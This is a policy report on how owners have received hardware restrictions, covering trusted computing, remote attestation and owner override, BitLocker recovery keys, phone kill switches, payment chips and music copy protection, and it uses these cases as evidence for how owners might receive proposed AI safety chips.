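# Hardware that protects its owner and hardware that restrains its owner: public acceptance, compliance and AI safety chips

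## When does hardware protect its owner, and when does it restrain the owner?

A hardware restriction is a built-in function that stops a device from doing something it otherwise could. Phones, cars, printers and laptops all contain some. Disk encryption and anti-theft locks protect the device's owner, while copy protection, repair locks and emissions controls restrain the owner for someone else's benefit. Some AI researchers now propose chips that would block unsafe actions by AI systems even when the chip's owner wanted those actions to proceed. The reception of older restrictions is the nearest thing to evidence about how owners would respond to such chips.

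One laptop can have both kinds of lock, and they may well use the same security chip. Each depends on a secret key that the person at the keyboard cannot extract. The designers of disk encryption expected that person to be a thief and wanted to keep him from reading the owner's files, whereas the designers of the film player's lock expected the owner and wanted to keep her from copying a film she had rented.

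John Gilmore made an early forecast of how consumers would respond to the two kinds of hardware. It came up in a mailing-list debate over the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), an industry consortium that wrote the specification for a PC security chip and later became the Trusted Computing Group (TCG). In *responding to claims about TCPA*, Gilmore (2002) wrote that he had advised the chip maker Intel on security and privacy for a few years. *TCPA/Palladium user interst vs third party interest* (Back, 2002) quotes his advice that Intel should "draw clean lines" between features that protect the owner from third parties and features that protect third parties from the owner. Gilmore predicted that well-informed consumers would accept the first kind and reject the second, and that if a chip mixed the two, they would have to reject all of it. He offered no data, but the prediction is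 clear enough to test.

### Four roles and one test

The owner is the person or organisation that holds title to the device. The user operates it and may be someone else, such as an employee using a company laptop. The beneficiary is whoever is better off because of the restriction. The controller is whoever can set, change or lift the restriction.

A device's owner and user, the party that benefits from a restriction on it, and the party that controls that restriction are often not all the same. In *Improving End-user Security and Trustworthiness of TCG-Platforms*, Kursawe and Stüble (2003) describe a company that wants to stop its staff from replacing the installed software. The company owns the computers, benefits from the restriction and controls it, while only the users are restricted. With a rented film, the studio benefits, but a software company may control the player. An owner can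 therefore approve of what a restriction does and still object to who controls it.

Whether hardware protects or restrains its owner depends on whom its designers treated as the adversary. Seth Schoen, staff technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights organisation, told the consortium in *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95* (2004) that anyone who assesses a security system has to ask whose policy it enforces and against what sorts of attackers. Security engineers call the answer a threat model, and they use "attacker" without moral judgment. The attacker is a thief in the case of disk encryption, but with copy protection, as the blog Educated Guesswork explains, the player runs on a computer that belongs to the attacker, "which is to say you". If the design lets a well-informed owner switch the restriction off with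 her own password, the designers did not treat her as the adversary.

The adversary test identifies who is restrained, but not who benefits. An owner-serving restriction benefits the owner by keeping outsiders such as thieves away from the device. A third-party-serving restriction limits the owner for the benefit of a vendor or rights holder, other users, or the public. If it benefits the public, this report calls it a public-safety restriction. Emissions controls are one example, and EFF suggests another in *WEI?*, its attack on a Google plan to let websites verify a visitor's browser and operating system. EFF accepts there that voting-machine vendors might reasonably verify the configuration of machines in the field.

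People tend to forget that restraining a computer's owner can benefit other users. Schoen's 2004 comments describe Netrek, an old open-source online game whose servers admit only approved copies of the playing program, so that nobody can cheat with an altered one. Most players want this restriction, but it also means that a player who builds her own version from the public source code cannot play with it until the developers approve it.

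People also often disagree about who benefits. Google's engineers said their browser check would help users by reducing fraud, cheating and fake reviews. EFF conceded that this was arguably true in part, but said the gains would go to commercial services and reach users only if the services spent the extra profit on them.

Serving the owner's interest also differs from obeying the owner's choice. Suppose a fraudster telephones the owner and talks her into switching off a safeguard on her laptop. The chip receives the same password and button press as it would if she had not been tricked. Obeying her would fail to protect her, but overriding her to serve her interest would mean treating her as the adversary. Schoen (2003), in *Difference between TCPA-Hardware and a smart card*, called rules that override the owner for her own good "paternalist" security policies and saw no engineering answer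 to the dilemma. He wrote that anyone who can impose paternalistic security can probably abuse it, while an owner with total control can always fall for a trick.

### How one chip can do both jobs

Four mechanisms do most of the work, and all of them can serve either side.

**Secure boot** controls which software may start. *How secure boot and trusted boot can be owner-controlled* describes the common design. The manufacturer burns a hash, a short fingerprint, of a public key into one-time fuses in the main processor. When the device starts, it runs the first program only if the program's digital signature is valid for that key. That program can then check the next one in the same way. This blocks unsigned malicious code, but it also blocks an operating system that the owner wrote herself, because in this design only the vendor has the private key needed to sign it.

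In Boing Boing's *The coming civil war over general purpose computing* (2012), "lockdown" means that the chip comes with a preset list of trusted signers, and "certainty" means that the owner chooses them. Kursawe and Stüble sketch how "certainty" could work. The start-up code compares the software with a list of configurations the owner selected, and halts if there is no match. Alternatively, it displays the name the owner gave the configuration, or "unknown", and waits for the owner's passphrase.

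**Sealed storage** ties data to particular software on a particular machine. PCs usually do this with a trusted platform module (TPM), a small chip on the motherboard. Software on the PC takes fingerprints of programs and sends them to the chip, which stores them in registers. Pohlmann's lecture slides stress that the TPM inspects nothing by itself. A program can then seal a file so that the decryption key is available only when the same software runs on the same computer. Schoen's *Trusted Computing* gives the example of a private diary. If a virus mails the encrypted diary to strangers, as the SirCam worm did with people's documents, they can't read it. A software publisher can use the same function to prevent rival word processors from opening the owner's files.

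**Remote attestation** is a signed report from a device that informs a distant party what software the device is running. It goes roughly as follows:

1. The distant party, say a bank, sends the computer a random number, so that nobody can replay an old report.
2. The TPM signs that number together with the contents of its registers, using a private key that never leaves the chip.
3. The bank checks that the signature comes from a genuine TPM. In the version that mjg59, in *A short introduction to TPMs*, describes, the bank asks an intermediary that vouches for the key without revealing which chip it belongs to.
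4. The bank compares the fingerprints with those it accepts, and decides whether to deal with the computer.

The fingerprints carry no verdict on whether the software is good. They show only whether it is the same as before.

A **secure element** is a tamper-resistant chip that stores keys and uses them internally, so the keys never leave it. Many newer devices have something similar called a "secure enclave", which EFF describes as a hardened subsystem that nobody can change without the manufacturer's permission. Neither a thief nor the cardholder can copy the key out of a payment card, but the cardholder has no reason to. If the chip holds a film's decryption key, the owner may well want to copy it, and the same protection prevents that.

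Jerrold Leichter thought that protection always brings restraint. He argued on a cryptography mailing list that any secure system able to do what people want could also do what they do not want. Wagner (2003), in *example*, answered that good secure systems can be built without the attestation feature, and that the outcome depends on who has control.

In a later message, *Difference between TCPA-Hardware and a smart card*, Wagner (2003) separates attestation directed by the owner from attestation directed by third parties. The difference is whether the owner knows the signing key. If the manufacturer creates the key and never lets the owner learn it, outsiders can rely on the attestation report even if they distrust her. If the owner creates the key and knows it, she and anyone who trusts her can still rely on the report, but a record company can't use it to enforce copy protection because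 she could sign whatever she liked.

### Schoen's objection and owner override

Schoen made the fullest case against attestation that the owner cannot influence in his October 2003 report for EFF. He welcomed most of the proposed hardware, including sealed storage, but objected that the attestation design did not distinguish applications that defend owners against attack from applications that "protect a computer against its owner".

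Without attestation, nobody can be sure remotely what software a person runs, so nobody can reliably punish her for running the wrong kind. Some banks at the time claimed to require Microsoft's browser, but customers with other browsers set them to identify themselves as Microsoft's. Schoen (2003), in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*, compares this uncertainty with the secret ballot. The secret ballot protects voters from bribes and threats because they cannot prove how they voted, and attestation removes the equivalent protection for computer users by proving what software they run.

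Schoen's remedy was owner override, a feature that lets the owner, and only the owner, decide what the device attests. *Give TCPA an Owner Override* specifies that an owner who is physically present can make the TPM sign a report as if its registers held values she chose. The 2003 report adds that she must also present the owner's credentials. A company can therefore still police its employees' laptops, because it owns them.

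Take a bank and a film service, each of which demands an attestation before it will deal with a customer's laptop.

| State of the customer's software | Without override | With override |
|---|---|---|
| The approved program, unaltered | The report matches and the service opens | The same |
| Altered by a virus, without the owner's knowledge | The report does not match and the service can refuse | The same, so long as the service knows which chip is the customer's |
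| Altered by the owner on purpose | The report does not match and the service can refuse | The owner can report the approved values and the service opens |

With owner override, attestation in effect shows only that the software has not changed without the owner's knowledge. The bank loses little, because it mainly fears the virus, as the customer does. The film service loses everything it wanted from attestation, because it fears the customer, who can now run a player that saves copies and report the approved one.

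The proviso in the table matters because of an attack that Schoen himself identified a few months after his report. An attacker infects a customer's laptop and diverts its connection through his own computer. When the bank asks for an attestation, the laptop produces an accurate one that shows the tampering, but the attacker discards it. He then uses override on his own computer, as its owner is entitled to do, to sign the values of a clean machine. The bank receives a valid signature from a genuine chip and gives him access to the account. To prevent this, the bank must learn beforehand, through a separate channel, which chip belongs to which customer. A company's IT department can easily do that for its own machines, but it is expensive for a bank with millions of customers. Schoen accepted that override might make attestation less useful for some purposes.

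He also acknowledged that override removes some assurances by design. Game servers can no longer exclude cheats, and projects that spread a calculation over volunteers' computers cannot be sure that the results are honest. Override also undermines copy protection and makes paternalist policies hard to enforce. He judged the trade worthwhile because PCs had offered none of these assurances before.

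Wagner considered several business uses and found that override disrupted none of them. His argument is convincing for public kiosks and company PCs, where the owner is the one who wants the assurance, but less so for a customer who wants to know how a distant server handles her backup files. He asked why she would send sensitive data to administrators she did not trust. People do, however, and a branch of engineering called confidential computing has developed around that case. In *Move fast, make shit*, deeglaze describes the effort to remove the cloud host's own control software from the list of things a customer must trust. Here a large cloud company owns the hardware but the protection is for its customer, who would lose that assurance if the host could override the report.

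Owner override therefore distinguishes restrictions by whom they guard against, regardless of whom they benefit. It would defeat a film studio's lock and a public-safety check in the same way, because both need a report that the owner cannot falsify.

### The replies to owner override

Vendors showed little interest. Some told Schoen that it would be hard to build an override that people could use but that fraudsters could not talk them into using. Others, he reported in 2004, said that a company's contractual promise to protect another firm's trade secrets is worth less if the company can override its own machines.

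*EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003), a post on the blog Unlimited Freedom, was harsher. It compared override to repairing digital certificates by letting anyone forge them, and argued that EFF would do better to ask for attestation to be removed altogether. This overstates the problem, since the owner can still learn about the virus, but Schoen's own attack shows that the objection has some merit. The blogger also argued that the main cause of lock-in is sealed storage, which EFF approved of. Schoen's report had blamed attestation for lock-in and said that sealed storage makes it worse. In *Owner Override*, the German legal scholar Stefan Bechtold notes that a service could deal only with programs that know a certain secret and use sealed storage to keep that secret inside its own program, which override would not prevent.

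The underlying disagreement was about consent. Unlimited Freedom argued that attestation only adds options, because some services would never exist without it and customers who dislike the terms can decline them. A participant in the thread *example* likewise saw no loss of control as long as the owner decides when to attest. Schoen replied that being able to switch a feature on and off gives owners little control, and that they would be under heavy pressure to agree.

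Later events give him some support. In 2004 he could answer a TCG draft, which suggested that a bank without attestation "might not stay solvent for long", by pointing out that banks did not insist on it. By 2023, banking apps and Google Pay were the most common examples of Android software that used attestation to limit what users could run, according to *Web Environment Integrity API* (Cox, 2023). Users had therefore come under pressure to accept attestation, but this does not show that the banks needed it to survive, or that the same services would have existed without it.

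Bechtold himself objected that override does too little, because of the sealed secret, and also too much, because it disables every service whose threat model includes a malicious user. Bechtold (2003), in *Owner Override and Distributed Computing*, names shared computing projects alongside copy protection as examples. He also objected that override might in some circumstances be illegal under laws against bypassing copy protection. As an alternative, he suggested a legal rule under which services would always receive true reports but could turn a customer away only for security reasons. AOL, for example, could not shut out Yahoo's messaging program merely because it was Yahoo's. He admitted that a company could easily present a commercial motive as a security reason.

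Kursawe and Stüble proposed an intermediate design, which Bechtold took up. The owner registers a configuration, and when the TPM finds exactly that configuration, it reports substitute values along with the true ones, which are encrypted so that only the chip's vendor can read them. The bank cannot tell at the time which program the customer is using. If she later sues over a loss, the vendor or the court can decrypt the record, and she bears the loss herself if she used an unsupported program. In *Owner Override III*, Bechtold interprets this as a move from a property rule to a liability rule, because the service gives up its right to refuse and gains a right to have responsibility settled afterwards. He doubted that this would always be enough, since some providers will only deal with a customer whose software they know in advance. His doubt seems right, because settling responsibility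 afterwards works for a disputed bank transfer but does much less for a film that has already leaked or for any harm that money cannot undo.

Schoen himself moved towards compromise in 2004, sketching some alternative designs. One was a chip whose reports only named partners could verify, after some deliberate step offline. Another was "slow attestation", which takes so much computation to check that a firm could verify a few business partners but not the general public. Both would preserve assurance between organisations while making attestation hard to impose on consumers in bulk.

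### Acceptance, adoption and compliance

The argument over pressure shows that a restriction can work without being popular. Acceptance is the willingness to buy, keep or support a restriction, and researchers measure it through surveys, sales or votes. Adoption means only that the restriction is present and active on people's devices. Compliance means leaving the restriction working and staying within its limits, whether or not one approves of it.

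Someone who wants to replace her phone's operating system, but keeps the original because her banking app requires it, has adopted the restriction and complies with it without accepting it. Schoen's comments to Intel describe an even weaker form of consent, in which someone who never opted in to attestation can lose access to services she used before, once enough other people have opted in. Sales are good evidence of acceptance only where buyers could have bought a comparable device without the restriction.

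Conversely, a person can vote for a rule and then disable the device that enforces it on her own machine. Circumvention means disabling or bypassing a restriction on a device one owns or uses. It differs from override, which the designers provide for. When CITP Blog's *Fixing Trusted Computing* endorsed Schoen's proposal, one reader asked why anybody needed it, since hardware modifications would within weeks let people send any attestation they wished. A reply pointed out that attacks on hardware cost far more than attacks on software, and that copyright law might deter anyone who offered to help. A low rate of circumvention can therefore mean that owners are content, that the lock is expensive to break, or that owners fear the law. Gilmore's forecast concerned only what informed consumers would accept, and a restriction they reject in his sense may still work in most of their machines.

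## Why did people accept disk encryption, anti-theft locks and payment chips?

Disk encryption, anti-theft locks and payment chips all keep outsiders away from something that belongs to the owner. Gilmore predicted that well-informed consumers would accept such hardware, and all three are now ordinary parts of laptops, phones and bank cards. But few owners studied the options and asked for protection. Usually a manufacturer, a bank or a legislature chose it for them, and they kept it.

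### Disk encryption and the spare key

Disk encryption scrambles a drive so that a thief who steals the laptop cannot read the files. BitLocker, Microsoft's version for Windows, uses sealed storage on most PCs to tie the decryption key to the laptop's TPM, so a thief cannot read the files by moving the drive to another computer. The protection also stops the police. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears* (2026) cites a 2025 court document in which a forensic expert for the US immigration agency ICE admitted that the agency had no tools for breaking into BitLocker devices.

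The TPM cannot distinguish a thief from an owner who has just had her motherboard replaced, and it may not release the key to either. BitLocker therefore creates a recovery key, a long number that unlocks the drive without the TPM. Anyone with a copy can read the files, so control over the files depends on where the copies are.

An owner can keep her recovery key on a USB stick, but Microsoft encourages her to store it on its servers, and for many users of Windows 11 this happens by default during setup. This is convenient because people forget passwords and often have no other copy of their data. In the survey behind Consumer Reports' *Smartphone thefts drop as kill switch usage grows* (2015), only 33 percent of American respondents had backed up the data on their phones to a computer or an online service. The other two thirds would lose everything on the device if they were locked out and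 had no spare key.

A drawback of that convenience became public in January 2026, when Forbes reported that Microsoft had given the FBI the recovery keys to three laptops. The FBI had a search warrant and was investigating alleged fraud in Guam's pandemic unemployment programme. According to Gizmodo's *Microsoft Reportedly Turned Over BitLocker Encryption Keys to the FBI*, this was the first known case. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft is Giving the FBI BitLocker Keys* (2026) puts the number of such handovers at about 20 a year, which seems too high. Microsoft's spokesman, Charles Chamberlayne, told Forbes that the company receives around 20 requests a year and cannot fulfil many of them because the owners never uploaded their keys.

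Twenty requests a year is very few for software as common as Windows, but critics objected more to the design than to the number. Senator Ron Wyden thought it irresponsible to ship products that let a company secretly hand over its users' keys. Jennifer Granick, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, worried about what foreign governments with poor human rights records would demand. Chamberlayne replied that customers are in the best position to decide how to manage their keys. But a person who clicks through the setup screens hasn't made that decision. They get encryption and Microsoft's custody of the key together, and may not know about either.

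Matt Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, argued that users don't have to choose between recovery and privacy, since Apple and Google offer recovery without being able to read the keys. Readers of Schneier on Security suggested that Microsoft could do the same by encrypting the stored recovery key with another key inside the laptop's TPM, or by deriving the encryption from the user's password. Either method would prevent Microsoft from unlocking the disk, but the first fails if the chip breaks and the second fails if the owner forgets the password, which are cases the recovery key is meant to handle. A design that keeps the vendor from unlocking the disk has to rely on some other secret that the owner still has, perhaps on a second device, and if she loses that too, she can't recover her files. Microsoft could reasonably offer this as an option. Making it the default would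 protect more people from warrants, but more people would also lose access to their own files.

There are few good figures on how many people encrypted their disks before and after encryption became the default. The closest comparison is with the phone screen lock, which owners had to set up themselves in the mid-2010s. Consumer Reports found that 46 percent of Americans surveyed used a four-digit PIN or something stronger. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (2016) reports that just over half of phone owners in the 2014/15 Crime Survey for England and Wales said they used a PIN or lock code. The share was 76 percent among people aged 16 to 24 and 10 percent among those over 75. About half of owners therefore went without a PIN, even though it was free and took only a few seconds to set. Disk encryption takes longer to understand and guards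 against a loss that most people never suffer, so owners were probably no more likely to seek it out.

### Anti-theft locks

Encryption protects the files, but a thief can still erase the device and sell it. Apple introduced Activation Lock with the iOS 7 operating system in September 2013 to remove that resale value. The lock turns on when the owner sets up Find My iPhone, Apple's tracking tool. Then nobody can wipe and reactivate the phone, switch off the tracking or sign out of the owner's account without her Apple ID and password, as TechRadar's *iOS 7 Activation Lock means fewer thieves can be bothered to steal* describes.

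The owner holds the password, but Apple runs the account system that checks it, so the two share control. The lock is free, but it causes problems if she forgets the password, or if she sells the phone without signing out and the buyer can't use it.

Public officials were the most vocal in asking for such locks. In June 2013 New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, and San Francisco's district attorney, George Gascón, started Secure Our Smartphones, a campaign for manufacturers to fit phones with a "kill switch" that would make them useless if stolen. They later led it together with London's mayor, Boris Johnson. William Duckworth, a statistician at Creighton University, calculated that the technology could eventually save American consumers $3.4 billion, counting replacement handsets and part of what people spend on phone insurance.

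Owners had shown only modest interest in locks they had to install themselves. In the 2014/15 Crime Survey, 18 percent of women and 23 percent of men said they had installed an app that could lock their phone remotely, fewer than had bought insurance.

#### What California required

California's 2014 kill-switch law, published in Justia's *2017 California Code* (2017), covers smartphones made from July 2015 onwards and sold new in the state. Each phone must have a lock that can block an unauthorised user from calls, texts, browsing and apps, and that survives a factory reset. The lock must be reversible, so that an owner who recovers her phone can use it again. A seller who knowingly breaks the rule risks a penalty of $500 to $2,500 per phone.

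The statute requires the phone to prompt its owner to enable the lock during setup. She may decline or switch it off at any time, but only she or somebody she has chosen may do so. News reports often described the lock as a compulsory default, which slightly overstated the law, and Priezkalns's *Smartphone 'Kill Switch' Is No Cure for Crime* mentions a debate about whether laws should make it one. A weaker Minnesota law, passed a few months earlier, required manufacturers to include the technology but left customers to turn it on themselves.

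The wireless industry objected at first. CTIA, its US trade association, suggested that someone might maliciously trigger a kill switch and leave a customer unable to make an emergency call, according to Bustle's *Why iPhone Thefts Are Dropping Around The World*. California's legislature addressed part of this concern. A locked phone there can still call 911 and receive emergency alerts, and a malicious lock can be reversed. An intruder with the owner's password could still lock her out, but she faced the same risk with any online account.

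Industry opposition did not last. Time reported that Apple, AT&T, Google, Nokia and Samsung were among the companies that signed a voluntary commitment on anti-theft technology. After California's law passed, manufacturers indicated that most phones sold in the United States would meet its standard, because they did not want to build a separate model for one state, according to CalWatchdog's *Smartphone kill-switch mandate takes effect* (2015). The law therefore also affected phone owners in states whose legislatures had never voted on it.

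Another worry was that the authorities could use the lock, for example to silence phones at a protest. The statute does not forbid government requests to do this, but subjects them to an existing section of California's Public Utilities Code on interruptions of communications service. This safeguard is legal rather than technical, so its strength depends on courts and companies applying it.

Anti-theft locks can also make used phones hard to resell. Farrell (2015), in *Preventing phone theft and robbery*, describes a Canadian firm that bought phones by post and refused to pay for an Apple device unless the seller had disabled Find My iPhone. An honest seller can do that in a minute, but a refurbisher who receives a working phone from a dead customer's family or an office clearance may have nobody to ask for the password. Californian law allows only the owner or someone she chooses to disable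 the lock, which leaves him no way to unlock the phone. The law does not require phones sold second-hand to have a lock, which helps him sell older phones but not locked ones. An exception for traders would be hard to write because a thief could claim to be a refurbisher.

#### Did theft fall because of the lock?

iPhone thefts fell in several cities soon after Activation Lock appeared. Police recorded 38 percent fewer in San Francisco and 24 percent fewer in London in the six months after its release than in the six months before. Officials credited kill switches with these and later falls (AFP, *Smartphone kill switches credited with stifling theft*, 2015), and New York's police commissioner said the timing was "no coincidence". All these falls came before California's law took effect, so they are evidence about Apple's product, not the mandate.

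The totals that SFBay published for San Francisco allow a closer look. Subtracting the iPhones gives the figures for all other smartphones.

| Robberies in San Francisco | 2013 | 2014 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhones | 1,559 | 936 | −40% |
| Other smartphones | 809 | 792 | −2% |
| All smartphones | 2,368 | 1,728 | −27% |

iPhones accounted for nearly all of the decline, as one would expect if the lock worked. But robberies and thefts of all kinds in the city also fell that year, by 22 percent according to CIO's *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction* (2015). If iPhone robberies had followed that trend, there would have been about 1,216 in 2014. There were 280 fewer, so on this rough estimate the lock could explain a little under half of the fall in iPhone robberies.

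Even that may overstate the lock's effect, because some thieves probably switched to other phones. WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014) reports that Schneiderman gave this explanation when thefts of Samsung products rose in New York. When a thief switches, the iPhone owner gains but a Samsung owner is robbed instead, so the public gains nothing. Switching also complicates comparisons between brands, because thefts of other phones no longer reliably show what would have happened without the lock. Results for Apple's lock varied by city, too. Priezkalns, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that iPhone thefts fell in Austin and Oakland but rose 32 percent in Seattle.

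The Behavioural Insights Team, a British company that began as a government unit, made the most serious attempt to separate the lock's effect from the trend in thefts. It analysed Metropolitan Police records of phone thefts in London using regression discontinuity, a method that looks for a break in a series at a known date. Around the launch of iOS 7, thefts of iPhones first rose slightly, as they often do when a new phone comes out, and then declined. The team attributed the decline to the new security features because it was statistically significant and no other make of phone showed the same pattern. The lock was supposed to deter theft by making stolen iPhones less valuable, and the Home Office and Behavioural Insights Team's *Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (2014) cites police intelligence that their black-market value had fallen.

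This is better evidence than a before-and-after count, but it has limits. The data end in early January 2014, less than four months after the launch. Two new iPhone models went on sale at the same time as iOS 7, and the team didn't estimate the size of the effect. Later national figures are consistent with the team's account but don't prove it. The share of phone owners in England and Wales who had a phone stolen fell from 1.7 to 1.2 percent between the 2013/14 and 2014/15 surveys. In a 2016 paper, the Behavioural Insights Team described the new locks as a likely cause but said nobody could be certain. Apple's share of phones stolen in London rose from 56 to 58.8 percent, although the weekly number of stolen iPhones fell by about a fifth. If Apple's lock had been much better than its rivals' at deterring thieves, Apple's share should have fallen.

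Car immobilisers, which stop an engine from starting without the right key, make it more plausible that this kind of lock can work. In an American comparison, cars with factory-fitted immobilisers had 80 percent less theft than a matched group without them (*Crime opportunity theory*).

*The great American car crime decline* quotes a systematic review in which 15 of the 16 studies found that immobilisers had reduced vehicle theft, and the reduction outweighed any shift in theft towards unprotected cars.

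Smartphone thefts in San Francisco kept falling after California's law took effect. By 2017 they were 50 percent below their 2013 level and 22 percent below the previous year's, according to MacSurfer's *Cellphone kill switches kill cellphone snatchers*. Gascón credited the law, but he had sponsored it, and he offered no comparison with places without such a law.

Thieves also adapted. Farrell had warned that criminals might defeat a reversible lock, as they had defeated earlier phone blacklists by reprogramming the handsets. The Metropolitan Police's more recent *Met Police urges phone manufacturers to fix security issues fuelling thefts* traces 4,177 iPhones stolen in London. Activation Lock was on in 70 percent of them, yet 84 percent later connected to Apple's network, mostly from abroad. If both percentages refer to the whole sample, at least 54 percent of the phones had the lock on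 and still reconnected. A connection does not prove that somebody was using the phone normally, but the police took it as a sign of a flourishing export trade. They want Apple and Google to refuse service worldwide to any phone that its user reports as stolen. That would make theft less profitable, but it would give the companies more control over phones they have already sold, so a false report could do more damage.

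### Payment chips

A magnetic stripe carries the same data at every purchase, so anyone who copies it can make a working duplicate of the card. The chip on a modern card prevents this with a secret key that only the chip and the bank hold. For each purchase, the terminal sends the chip the amount and a random number. The chip uses its key to compute a code from these and a running count of its transactions, and the bank checks the code by repeating the calculation. A thief who records the code cannot use it for a second purchase.

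The bank controls the payment chip entirely, but cardholders give up almost nothing apart from a slower checkout and, in many countries, having to remember a PIN. They did not choose the chip, which came in the post when their old cards expired. The pressure to adopt fell on shops and banks. Card networks changed their liability rules so that whichever side had failed to move to chips paid for counterfeit-card fraud, and the change reached most American shops in October 2015. Shops could keep their old terminals if they were willing to bear the losses.

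Chips make counterfeit cards much less useful in shops, but they don't protect online purchases that need only the card number. As chips spread, fraudsters shifted toward online fraud, much as some phone thieves shifted to phones without anti-theft locks.

Phone payments caused a dispute that plastic cards had not. Apple Pay protects the owner's card details with a secure element in the iPhone. The phone connects to the payment terminal by near-field communication (NFC), a short-range radio link, and Apple let no other wallet app use the NFC antenna for payments in shops. The European Commission opened a formal investigation in June 2020. In May 2022 it sent Apple its objections, with the preliminary view that Apple had abused a dominant position by shutting out rival wallets, which left iPhone users with less choice.

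The European Commission's *Commission accepts commitments by Apple opening access to 'tap and go' technology* (2024) describes the settlement that ended the case in July 2024. Apple promised to give rival wallets free access to NFC in the European Economic Area for ten years. Owners can make a rival wallet their default, open it with a double click and approve payments with Face ID. The Commission made these promises binding and can fine Apple up to 10 percent of its turnover for breaking them, but it did not find that Apple had broken the law.

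Rivals did not get access to the secure element. They have to use host card emulation, a software method that stores payment credentials without that chip. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said in remarks published by EU Reporter (2024) that host card emulation was equivalent to the secure element in security and user experience, and easier to implement. Android wallets already worked this way (Fortune, 2024). If Vestager was right, Apple could have opened its phones to other wallets without making payments less safe, and excluding them protected Apple's business more than it protected the phone's owner.

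The iPhone therefore combined a chip that protects the owner's card details with an access rule that limited which wallets the owner could use. Banks, app developers, card issuers and financial associations replied to the Commission's consultation. They wanted access to the chip and did not object to its use in protecting card details from thieves.

### Did anyone ask for them?

People actively demanded all three protections, but much of the demand did not come from the devices' owners. Prosecutors and mayors campaigned for kill switches, and card networks used liability rules to spread payment chips. Owners mostly went along. One reason, from behavioural research, is that people do not think about security or value it unless something prompts them, as Civil Service Quarterly (2014) put it when explaining why British officials decided to publish theft risks for each phone model.

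Price also matters. Many participants interviewed for *Smartphone users* said they would not pay for protection or backup software because they thought their phones' built-in features were enough. One thought the risk was "almost zero" because a thief would have to reset his locked phone before using it, which would delete everything. He probably would not have paid for more protection. This gives manufacturers a reason to include security in the phone's price and turn it on by default.

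*Smartphone theft down in San Francisco thanks to recent state law* (Hollyfield, 2017) describes the same attitude. Some of the people reporters interviewed had never heard of the kill-switch law but liked it once they learned what it did. Their approval was real, but it required nothing of them. A few street interviews about falling crime cannot show how many owners would have bought the lock, or tolerated one that inconvenienced them.

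Whether owners keep a protection they can turn off is somewhat better evidence. A Californian can switch off her phone's anti-theft lock, and a Windows user can turn off BitLocker or move her recovery key to a USB stick. People who know about these options and leave the protection on have at least no strong objection to it. Many do not know about them, and their adoption is little evidence of acceptance. Owners who never noticed a lock because it never stopped them from doing anything are also a weak test of Gilmore's forecast.

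## Why did people resist copy protection and vendor lock-in?

Copy protection and vendor lock-in restrain a device's owner so that someone else can make more money from her. Gilmore predicted that informed consumers would reject such hardware. Many people objected, some loudly, but several heavily locked products sold extremely well.

People can resist a lock by complaining, refusing to buy, circumventing it, or changing the law. Complaining takes little effort and satisfied customers seldom write in, so complaints may overstate opposition. Refusing to buy hurts the seller, but sales also fall for reasons unrelated to locks. Circumvention shows that people want something the lock prevents, though they may only want to watch a film without paying. A new law needs a majority, but most of that majority may never have cared much about the issue.

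### How a lock ties content to a player

The seller encrypts a song or film and gives the key only to approved players. An approved player decrypts the content to play it but does not save an unlocked copy. A film disc carries its key in encrypted form, and every approved player contains a secret that recovers it. For a download, the seller's server usually issues a key that works only on devices the buyer has registered.

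*Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (Zhang, 2014) describes how copy protection restricted customers of the early online music shops. In 2003 a song from Apple's iTunes store would play on any iPod in the household, but it was harder to move between computers. Songs from Microsoft's Zune store would not play on other companies' devices, and buyers risked losing their music if a service closed. American law supported these locks through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which introduced criminal penalties for supplying tools whose main purpose is to break them.

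A content lock has to hold against everyone, because one person who breaks it can share an unlocked copy with the whole internet. Pirates then have the more convenient product, and only paying customers are restricted by the lock. *Removal of restrictions can decrease music piracy* (2011) describes a mathematical model by marketing professors Dinah Vernik, Devavrat Purohit and Preyas Desai in which removing the locks can reduce piracy for this reason. The model shows only that this is possible, but record companies had already removed their locks by then, which provided real sales data.

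### What happened when record labels removed their locks

EMI, one of the four major record companies, announced in April 2007 that it would sell its whole catalogue without copy protection. Sony, Universal and Warner did not fully follow until April 2009, so for two years customers could buy similar albums with and without copy protection.

Zhang used this gap as a natural experiment. She collected monthly American sales of 5,864 albums by 634 artists, all released before EMI's decision. Using a method called difference-in-differences, she took the change in EMI's digital sales after April 2007 and subtracted the change at the other three companies over the same months. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all four equally, such as the growth of online shopping. She also controlled for each album's monthly CD sales, in case EMI's albums had become more popular.

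Removing the locks raised EMI's digital sales by about 10 percent. Other calculations gave 8 to 13 percent, and EMI's former head of digital operations told Zhang that the company had also seen a rise of about 10 percent. The result depends on one company's decision, and EMI's albums already sold better online than the others. But Zhang found no clear sign that EMI's lead was growing before it dropped the locks.

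The gain came from low-selling albums. Digital sales rose by 30 percent for albums that had sold fewer than 25,000 copies in their first three years, and by 24 percent for those that had sold fewer than 100,000. Sales of best-selling albums did not change significantly, but that estimate is very imprecise and is compatible with anything from a fall of about a third to a rise of nearly a quarter.

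Unlocking improved the hits just as much, so their sales should also have risen if customers had been refusing to buy locked music on principle. Zhang's explanation is that people shared unlocked files with friends, who discovered artists they had never heard and then bought their albums. She tested this with artists such as Al Green, who had released albums with EMI and with other companies. The other companies' less popular albums also sold more, even though they still had locks, so a dislike of locks can't explain the increase.

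Her study is therefore good evidence that locks reduced the record companies' sales, but much weaker evidence that buyers rejected locked songs. By the time the last three companies dropped the locks, Apple controlled more than 80 percent of online music sales, and it had built that position largely by selling locked songs.

### When copy protection paid

The best evidence on the other side comes from computer games. Publishers have used Denuvo, a protection system, on PC games since 2014. It gives each copy an authentication ticket that depends partly on the buyer's hardware, and it is integrated into the game's own code, which makes it slow to remove. Somebody usually "cracks" the game eventually and releases a version that runs without a ticket.

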